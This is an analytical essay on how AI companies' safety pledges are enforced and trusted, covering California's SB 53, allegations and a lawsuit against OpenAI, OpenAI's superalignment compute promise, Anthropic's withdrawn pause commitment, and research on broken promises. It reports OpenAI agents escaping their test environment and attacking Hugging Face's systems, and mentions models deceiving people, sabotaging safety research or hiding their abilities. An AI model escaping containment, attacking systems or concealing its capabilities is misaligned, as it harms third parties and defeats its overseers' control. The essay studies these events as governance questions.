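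When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Google excused its late Gemini model card by saying the release was experimental. That excuse would be harder to use now, because the rule exempts a release only if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

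A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

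Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A campaign group that spots a breach can complain publicly and hope the state acts.

### The Midas Project's allegations

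The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made such a complaint about OpenAI within six weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026 and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at this level to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

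OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had explained its reading only in the safety report released with the model. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

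The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it wrote the unclear sentence and benefited from it. If the attorney general accepts a company's reading whenever the text is unclear, a vague framework becomes safer for the company than a precise one.

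The second set of allegations depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

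OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. Because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, outsiders had more reason to want a loss-of-control rating than any other.

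OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework with each release, so the company would still need to explain why the tiers were missing. Publishing four numbers takes almost no effort. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a very modest, legally binding promise within weeks of making it.

Neither allegation has led to a publicly known penalty. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The maximum fine would depend on how a court counted violations. Four missing tiers for each of three releases could count as twelve violations, with fines of up to $12 million, or as one per release, with fines of up to $3 million.

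### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied mainly on older, broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers dangers and disturbances to the community at large. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both laws but not SB 53. That doesn't rule out an argument based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

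The case centres on the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before that agents were escaping from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

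OpenAI's public assurances matter to the unfair competition claim. According to Bonta, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. It said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments strong enough to keep them from escaping and doing real damage. Bonta calls these statements misleading and says OpenAI also failed to follow its own internal policies.

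The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. If OpenAI's testing endangered the public, it did so whether or not the company had called it safe. A developer that had said nothing about its safeguards could therefore still face that half of the lawsuit, but it would be much harder to accuse of deception.

The state's claims remain unproved. It will have to show what OpenAI knew before the attack, and that the company's assurances were misleading and not just too optimistic. A company can dispute what a word like "robust" means. The state must also persuade a court that careless testing of AI models can be a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and the BBC, found no report of a ruling or formal reply in court. OpenAI told reporters that most incidents had little or no impact and that the suit "appears to single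 out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found.

Investigators can demand information that campaigners can't, though a company may still resist. Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta complains that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

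Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

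A regulator has more leverage when the company wants something from it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta so that it could restructure its business. One term gave it a year to add one director to its nonprofit foundation's board who would not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI met that term as written by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects that this still left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards, and judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

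### A reason to promise less

If outsiders can use a company's promises against it in court, the company has a reason to make fewer and weaker ones. SB 53 strengthens this incentive because its good-faith exception covers only statements. The exception protects a company that honestly and reasonably says its safeguards work but turns out to be wrong, but not one that promises a difficult safeguard in its framework, tries hard and fails. A court could set a lower penalty for the company that tried, but that company would still have been safer promising less.

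The fine alone is too small to influence a company much. Suppose a company thinks it has a 40 percent chance of missing a promised safeguard that costs $50 million. Assuming one violation and certain enforcement, the expected fine is at most $400,000 (40 percent of $1 million). That gives the company little reason to build the safeguard or to avoid promising it. The company would worry more about legal bills, damaging internal documents and a court order to change how it trains models. Bonta is asking for such an order against OpenAI.

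A cautious company can replace "will" with "may", add an escape clause, or omit the hardest commitments. It can also put its legal promises in one document and its ambitions in another. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has two frameworks that are divided in a similar way.

It could be better for a company to keep its voluntary goals and its legally binding commitments in separate documents. Anthropic can set a difficult research goal in its voluntary policy without worrying that a missed date will count as a violation, so the goal can still motivate its staff to do more. If missing any public goal carried a legal penalty, Anthropic might publish only goals it was sure to meet.

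But under this arrangement, the promises readers find most reassuring may be the ones nobody can enforce. A reader who sees a strong commitment in the voluntary policy has to check whether it also appears in the legal one. The boundary between the two is uncertain, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary safety policy could fit that description whatever its title. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents, so Anthropic could not lawfully describe a safeguard in its voluntary policy as working if it knew otherwise.

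There isn't much evidence yet that SB 53 has made companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but by then Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before the governor signed the bill. xAI softened its wording in August 2025, also before the bill became law. OpenAI's legal framework gave it specific duties that its older framework did not.

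Public criticism, like a legal penalty, can lead companies to promise less. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky complains that people treated Anthropic's first policy as a "sacred cow" and regarded any loosening as dishonourable. If he had seen future changes that way, he writes, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023. He has an obvious interest in milder criticism, but the remark is plausible. If critics punish every retreat equally, companies will learn to make weaker pledges from the start. Karnofsky wants critics to judge each change on its merits, which would let a company abandon a bad promise without disgrace but would also let it abandon a good one if its explanation was persuasive.

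### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Before SB 53, outsiders could do little more than embarrass a company that broke its pledge. The best-documented attempt concerns OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to do this work, and said that it had no solution and that failure could endanger humanity.

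This commitment was ambitious because computing power is the resource that AI researchers compete for most, but it was also unclear. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of his sources described several possible readings. The table shows each as a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, with invented figures for the last row.

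| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 percent in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 percent in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years and still be on schedule. On all three readings, the amount also depends only on what OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips.

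Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortages had existed from the start. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the New Yorker, put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

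The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In May 2024 Sutskever left, and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work, less than a year into a four-year promise. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left over the following months, including the co-founder John Schulman. They left for various reasons, so the broken promise can't account for all the departures.

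Five senators then asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour the commitment, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). According to NDTV, OpenAI answered that it would, and described the commitment as 20 percent of its computing resources for "safety-related research over multiple years". OpenAI had originally promised the same percentage to one effort with a defined purpose. Safety-related research is a much wider category, and a company could count a lot of ordinary product testing towards it, so the reworded promise is nearly impossible to check.

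Public pressure worked better against OpenAI's exit agreements, which came up at the same time. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign them, and those who then criticised the company could lose their shares in it. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to fix it, and OpenAI told the senators that, with some exceptions, it would not enforce the agreements. This was a much easier concession for OpenAI than a fifth of its chips, and Google's improvement on model cards was easy too. These few cases suggest that embarrassing a company works when the change is easy for it to make.

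The agreements also show how easily the broken promise could have stayed secret. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop employees who work on critical risks from reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The law does not similarly protect them if they talk to journalists.

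The law might not have covered the promise itself. OpenAI announced it outside a safety framework, so the attorney general would probably have needed to prove that it was a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have answered that it meant what it said in July 2023. To disprove that, the state would have needed evidence of what the company's leaders were planning at the time.

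### Did protest change Anthropic's conduct?

Anthropic's critics have not got the pause commitment back. None of the four revisions that the company published by July 2026 restored it.

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Anthropic added a sentence about "strongly" considering a pause, which was the closest it came to a concession. Critics may have prompted the addition, but it placed no new duty on the company.

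The hacks by rogue agents and worries about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving are enough to explain why the company later paused some training and releases. Criticism may have made its leaders more willing to stop when something went wrong, but no public evidence separates that effect from the effect of alarm over the incidents. Restoring the commitment would also have been a burden, since Anthropic might soon have had to act on it.

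### Would a pause raise the alarm?

Some supporters of pause commitments hoped that governments might finally act if a leading company stopped work and said its next model was too dangerous. A company that used an escape clause to carry on could still give a similar public warning.

METR's 2023 proposal for scaling policies, which Karnofsky helped develop, would let a company continue past its own limits only if it thought its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate.

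Karnofsky now thinks the proposal overestimated how much tests would reveal. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but can't convince most people that it is high either. Anthropic had been in this zone on biological weapons risk since it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and its long laboratory trial did not settle how high the risk was.

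If Anthropic had stopped all development in May 2025, officials would have asked for proof of the danger, and the company would have had only inconclusive test results to show them. Competitors would have continued. If nothing terrible had then happened, people would have been less likely to believe the next warning. Karnofsky thinks a pause in these conditions would mostly look like "crying wolf".

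The argument is persuasive about biology in 2025, but part of it is about politics. A company can't sell a new drug without showing that it is safe, even if nobody has proved that it is deadly. If governments treated AI the same way, failing to show that the risk was low would be reason enough to stop, even in the grey zone. Karnofsky says they don't, and he sees little political appetite for it. A pause might help change that, because giving up revenue shows that a company takes its own warning seriously. But outsiders might also suspect that the pause is a publicity stunt or that the product isn't ready.

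The grey zone may also be narrower for some dangers than for others. OpenAI took only 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. Researchers can test such abilities by letting a model attack computers in a controlled setting and seeing whether it gets in. But they have to recruit people and watch them work in a laboratory for weeks or months to learn whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology.

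OpenAI's slowdown did not settle whether a pause alerts officials to danger, because they were already alarmed. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company on 10 August about the security incidents it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Bonta's investigation and lawsuit also began with the Hugging Face attack. On 14 September, according to Forlini, Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a slowdown with China. By then, the officials he was addressing had seen from the attack what the agents could do, which is the kind of evidence that is missing in the grey zone.

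Karnofsky's prediction about a pause with no visible incident remains untested. He accepts that a company's best option could someday be to pause on its own to "sound the alarm", depending on the evidence and the politics, and objects only to promising this in advance. Without such a promise, the company's leaders would make the decision when they had the most to lose by stopping.

Lawsuits have since made it riskier for a company to give the written warning in METR's clause. The company would be declaring that its own systems posed an immediate danger of catastrophe, and the four nonprofits suing the industry have shown how readily plaintiffs would quote that. Its lawyers would probably prefer a weaker statement, or a rewritten policy that avoided the need to invoke the clause. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their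 assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A company can therefore warn the state without giving plaintiffs a statement to quote, but the public won't see the warning.

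## How much trust does a broken pledge cost?

People's dislike of broken promises doesn't by itself make an ambitious safety pledge worse than a modest one. To measure how much trust a company loses by making a pledge and breaking it, we have to compare it with one that behaved the same way but never promised anything. Several experiments come close to this comparison, but their subjects judged game partners, friends and presidents rather than AI companies.

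### False promises in a trust game

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the participant could keep $6 or pass it on. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had scripted it to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw these choices even when they had kept their money.

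Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a handwritten note promising to return $12, and the other half received no message. Both groups experienced the same selfish behaviour, but only those who received the notes had been lied to.

The false promises led more people to pass their money in the second round. But the people who had received them were much slower to trust the partner again. By the sixth round, among participants who had heard nothing more from the partner, those who had been deceived were about 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money. The researchers conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. Their long-run figure of 37 points is extrapolated from a handful of good rounds, which is little evidence for such a strong claim.

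Before the third round, some participants received another note in which the partner promised to return $9 from then on. The table shows how many percentage points this new promise added to the share of people who passed their money.

| Round | No earlier promise | After two false promises |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | +7 | +10 |

A partner who had only been selfish could win most people over at once by promising to do better, but the same promise gained very little for a partner who had already broken two. An apology without a promise made no significant difference in either case.

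Lying also cost the partner money in the end. Averaged over all versions of the game, a lying partner would have made $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for a silent one. Over the next four, the liar would have made only $3.95 per round, against $6.48. The six-round totals are about $40 for the liar and $43 for the silent partner. The difference is small, and a company that cares mainly about the next year or two might still take the early gain.

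This experiment is the best evidence that a broken promise damages trust more than the same conduct without a promise. But it resembles safety-washing more closely than an ambitious commitment that failed. The partner in the game promised $12, returned nothing, gave no reason and never meant to pay, whereas Anthropic delivered a good part of what it had promised, withdrew the pause commitment before it had to pause, and published its reasons.

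In one way, the game made it easier for the liar to regain trust, because participants kept seeing the liar's good behaviour after they had stopped trusting it. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company, or a campaigner who stops reading its reports, may never learn that the company has improved.

### Is it safer to promise less?

*Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (Gneezy and Epley, 2014) looked at promises that people broke, kept or exceeded. In one experiment, 60 undergraduates earned money for solving puzzles but had more puzzles than they had time to solve. Each had a helper who promised to solve ten of them. The researchers had some helpers solve five, some ten and some fifteen.

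The students valued a kept promise more than a broken one, but the extra five puzzles made them no happier, and they didn't think the helper had worked any harder. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows that, on a scale from −5 to 5, people rated their happiness at about −3 when someone broke a promise, 4 when someone kept it and 3 when someone exceeded it. When the researchers asked people to imagine buying concert tickets online, those who got better seats than the company had promised were no more satisfied than those who got the seats they expected.

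This seems to favor modest pledges. In the first section's hypothetical, company A promised ten safeguards and delivered six, while company B promised four and delivered all four. If people judge companies as the students judged their helpers, they will prefer B even though A delivered more.

That inference goes beyond what the experiment tested. Every student had been promised ten puzzles, and the researchers varied only how many each student received. To compare the two companies properly, they would have to keep the number received the same and vary the number promised.

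There are other reasons for doubt. Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* points out that the participants mostly imagined promises, remembered old ones, or received help with pointless "puzzles" (counting zeros in a table). They also had no continuing relationship with the helper, whereas AI companies deal with the same regulators and researchers for years. The ratings measure how people feel, but if company A's two extra safeguards prevent a catastrophe, they are worth more than a lot of disappointment.

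Gneezy told Time that people do reward someone who exceeds their expectations when there was no promise. A company could therefore promise nothing and then do more than people expected. That might help its reputation, but staff would have no public goal to work towards and outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to.

### Presidents who back down

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by going back on a public threat. Michael Tomz measured it in a 2007 study that surveyed more than a thousand American adults, who read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use the military to push the invaders back, the invasion continued, and the president did nothing.

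The outcome was the same in both versions, but about half of respondents disapproved of the president who retreated, compared with about a third in the other version, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference was larger when the president had gone further before retreating, for example by moving forces into place, and among people who were active in politics.

This is the closest match for a company that promises to pause and then carries on, because the comparison is with a leader who took the same action but had promised nothing more. It suggests that the damage is real but survivable, since about half the respondents still did not disapprove, and that it is greater among some groups than others. Most of the public probably never read Anthropic's policy, while the people who follow AI safety closely include many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire.

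The 16-point figure may be too high for a safety pledge. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that some of the disapproval in such experiments comes from people who dislike the threat itself, and few people would dislike a promise to stop building dangerous models. But the figure may also be too low, because Tomz asked only whether people approved of how the president had handled the crisis. He didn't test whether they would believe the next threat, which is where Schweitzer and his colleagues found the greatest damage.

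A good excuse can reduce the loss of trust. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012 that Americans were considerably more forgiving when a president explained that new information had made backing down the right decision. Whether the president belonged to their own party mattered much less.

By that standard, Anthropic's explanations vary in quality. The ambiguous results of its tests count as new information, but competition doesn't, since the company already had serious rivals in 2023. Governments' failure to regulate was new compared with 2023, but Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was neither a recent discovery nor his main reason for the change.

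Respondents in these experiments accepted the president's new information as an excuse for breaking the pledge, even though they couldn't check it. This is worrying because an AI company knows far more about its models than the public does, so it could use the same excuse when it had learned nothing.

### Why hypocrites annoy people more than liars

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people resent hypocrites for sending a false signal. Listeners assume that someone who condemns a kind of behaviour doesn't do it. In the studies it reports, condemning bad behaviour was a more convincing sign of good character than a direct claim to behave well. When speakers turned out to do what they had condemned, people judged them more harshly than those who had lied about their own behaviour. For example, participants thought less of a character who illegally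 downloaded music and condemned the practice than of one who falsely denied doing it.

This may help explain why Anthropic gets so much criticism for a policy that outside reviewers still rate above its rivals'. Besides describing the company's plans, Anthropic's 2023 policy said that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, which was a judgement on how every developer ought to behave. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the change complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for not taking safety seriously at all.

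The researchers also tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. So admitting a failing can remove the extra penalty for hypocrisy, which is encouraging for a company that wants to withdraw a promise openly.

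But the honest hypocrites admitted their behaviour in the story, so nobody had spent years believing they behaved better. Anthropic corrected the impression in February 2026, after some people had trusted it for more than two years partly because of the pledge. Its admission ended the false signal, but the company kept the benefits it had already gained from it.

### What people did because of the pledge

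Reliance is what people do, or don't do, because they expect someone to keep a promise. It affects how much people lost when Anthropic changed its policy. Someone who had taken a job because of the policy may have lost a lot, while someone who had only read it lost little.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the Cambridge AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. He thought it plausible that the pledge had also helped to attract investors, but couldn't confirm it.

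Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He said the policy had definitely played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than earlier talk of not advancing the state of the art. He would not discuss fundraising. He said that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. His account is stronger evidence than the complaints of people who already distrusted Anthropic, because he works there and supports the new policy.

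Some people felt this had happened to them twice. Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When that assurance no longer held, people pointed to the scaling policy instead, and then that stopped holding too. Anthropic's defenders say it never firmly promised to stay behind the frontier, but Bloom's reaction still fits the trust game, where a new promise did little to restore trust in a partner who had already let people down.

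Mowshowitz concludes that outsiders should treat Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to assessing its internal models under the new policy, Habryka objected to the word, and Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" instead. Mowshowitz thinks "intending" is more accurate. He trusts a stand that a company takes today more than one it says it will take later, and he credits Anthropic for its public confrontation with the US Department of War.

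This discount seems right for promises that would be very expensive to keep, but too harsh for those that would cost little. Anthropic had a strong reason to drop the pause commitment but has almost none to skip a Risk Report, and it has kept most of its smaller promises so far. Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced in November, might meet his test, depending on how long it lasts and how much business the company gives up.

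A company's promises may also be weaker than a person's because the people who made them can leave. In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tried to separate a sense of duty to one's own word from guilt at disappointing someone. He let pairs of players exchange promises, then gave some of them new partners. Players felt less bound by a promise that somebody else had made to their new partner, even though that partner expected just as much. Ederer and Stremitzer (2014), in *Promises and Expectations*, found that the other person's expectations do matter to people who have made a promise.

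Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it published the 2023 policy, although he had helped develop the idea. His absence may have made it easier for him to see the policy as a draft, but it can't explain the whole decision, because Dario Amodei was chief executive both times.

### Do rivals' pledges lose credibility too?

If the company that seemed most likely to keep a costly promise drops it, people have reason to doubt other companies' promises. Mowshowitz reports that some close observers now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. He also fears that Anthropic's reasoning will make other companies less willing to accept costs for safety, though OpenAI's slowdown over Astra is evidence against this.

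An example with invented numbers shows how the doubt spreads. Suppose an outsider sees two possibilities, each with a 50 percent chance: competition forces companies to drop almost every costly pledge, or careful companies can resist it. In the first case, Anthropic has a 90 percent chance of dropping its pledge, and a rival has a 10 percent chance of keeping its own. In the second, Anthropic has a 30 percent chance of dropping its pledge, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of keeping its own. At the start, the outsider therefore gives the rival's pledge a 30 percent chance of surviving (the average of 10 and 50).

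Then Anthropic drops its pledge. That was three times as likely if competition usually wins, so the outsider now thinks that view is 75 percent likely to be right. The outsider's estimate of the chance that the rival will keep its pledge falls to 20 percent (three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 50), although the rival has done nothing.

How far the doubt spreads depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If Anthropic had blamed only its own bad drafting, outsiders would have learned little about other companies. Karnofsky puts design flaws first, but the company also argued that no developer can safely hold back alone. Every rival faces the same competition, so the argument that best excuses Anthropic also gives outsiders the most reason to doubt other companies' promises.

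A drop in trust isn't always harmful, because people may have trusted these pledges too much. They did if Karnofsky is right that no leading AI company will pause on its own because of a policy like this.

Distrust does more damage when a company would have kept its word. Stone and Stremitzer describe a prediction from economic theory that people will rely too little on a promise whenever they suspect the other side will have a selfish reason to break it. Suppose two AI companies each sincerely promise to pause if the other does. If neither believes the other, both continue. Anthropic's remaining pause commitments are vulnerable to this problem because they depend partly on what its competitors do. Verification can replace some of the missing trust, but the systems for it have to be built first.

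### The case for withdrawing early and openly

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment, actually pause, and accept falling behind. It could keep the commitment and later use the escape clause, but then it would be tempted to argue that its models added only a little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return, which is the option they prefer.

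Dropping the commitment was probably better than keeping a promise Anthropic didn't expect to honour. But the company could also have kept the commitment for the time being and announced that it seriously doubted it could meet it. People would have known not to rely on the commitment, and Anthropic would have had longer to see whether the safeguards or the politics improved.

Karnofsky gives several reasons against waiting in his post. He wanted to end the old policy's distortions and start improving the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, and he thought staff couldn't follow an achievable plan and an unachievable one at the same time. He also expected that a change at the last possible moment would look much worse, and that this moment could come fairly soon. Other developers might conclude that a company can scrap its commitments without consequences as soon as they become inconvenient.

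He concedes that drafting the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed the escape clause "wouldn't have obviously been the wrong call". His strongest point is still about timing. If a company drops a limit months before reaching it, people have time to object, leave or ask for a law, whereas they can only complain if it waits until the day it wants to release a model. Mowshowitz, who is much more critical of Anthropic, agrees that announcing the change was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later or rewriting it just before a release.

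When people discover a silent breach, they also have to wonder what else the company has hidden. An open withdrawal damages trust in the company's promises, but people may still trust what it says about the present. That trust is worth protecting because outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic's descriptions of its own models.

Anthropic changed its policy before it had to pause, but well after it began to doubt the commitment. Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025, thirteen months before the public heard about it. Many could also read drafts for at least three months before publication. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, so the company may not have made a firm decision until then. But someone who joined in the summer of 2025 because of the pause commitment was relying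 on a promise that future colleagues were already discussing how to replace. A short public notice that the commitment was under review would have been fairer.

A company that openly withdraws a pledge should still lose some trust, but much less than one that hides a breach. Mowshowitz argues that public anger was what enforced these commitments, so a company can't reasonably cite that anger as another reason to abandon them. If people forgave every withdrawal that came with a long explanation, a company could get out of any pledge by writing one. But if they punished an honest announcement as severely as a concealed breach, companies would have every reason to conceal their breaches.

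### Does a justified breach still wrong anyone?

The online commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of Anthropic's change tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka answered that both were right. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should abandon it, but also that people who break promises should be held accountable. These views are compatible if a promise still matters when breaking it would do more good.

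In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise binds because of what it does for the person who receives it. Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she means to make him sure, and both of them understand all this. On Scanlon's view, Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has a special justification.

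Scanlon separates the duty to keep a promise from a weaker duty to prevent losses. If Ann has carelessly let Ben expect something, and he will suffer if it doesn't happen, she must take reasonable steps to protect him, and warning him in time is often enough. If she promised it, a warning isn't enough, because Ben wanted to be sure that it would happen.

Among Anthropic's supporters, a casual reader of the 2023 policy, who saw on the first page that it would change, can probably claim only the weaker duty. Withdrawing the pledge early and openly mostly meets that duty. A person who asked an employee whether the pause was binding, was told that it was, and then took a job at the company has a much stronger claim. The employee may not have had the authority to promise anything on Anthropic's behalf, but if many employees gave the same assurance and the company knew, it had a responsibility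 to correct them.

In Scanlon's theory, whether Anthropic had a special justification for breaking its promise depends on who would have a serious complaint if the promise were kept, and who would have one if it were broken. Producing slightly more good in total isn't enough. Lower profits would be a weak excuse for abandoning a safety promise. Anthropic's official reason is more serious, because people could die if a pause really did hand the lead to reckless developers. Their complaint would outweigh that of an employee who chose the wrong job. So the moral case depends on a disputed prediction about what would happen if Anthropic paused.

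Anthropic made the promise largely to protect the public, then withdrew it on the grounds that doing so would protect the public better. If Ann makes Ben a promise, he can release her from it, but she can't release herself by deciding that she knows what is good for him. The public has no practical way to release a company from a promise. Anthropic could still have published a draft and asked for objections before its board voted, which would have been closer to asking permission.

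Not everyone accepts Scanlon's account. A strict consequentialist would say that breaking a promise involves no further wrong once a company has properly counted the harm to people who relied on it and to trust in general. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks a promise gives the other person a right to decide whether the promiser must act, even if that person didn't rely on the promise and wouldn't be harmed if it were broken. On her view, breaking a promise could wrong even someone who never believed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, says he never had any faith in Anthropic's policy. On Scanlon's account, he has little to complain about, because nobody succeeded in assuring him of anything.

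Habryka seems right that, if Anthropic's prediction about competitors is correct, the company was justified in dropping the pledge but still owes something to people who made serious decisions because of it. It gave them a detailed explanation. It could also make sure that employees who joined because of the pledge can leave without losing shares and can criticise the company freely afterwards. The justification can excuse withdrawing the pledge in 2026, but not the failure to correct people who, for more than two years, had thought it was firmer than it was.

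## How have ambitious and modest pledges fared in other fields?

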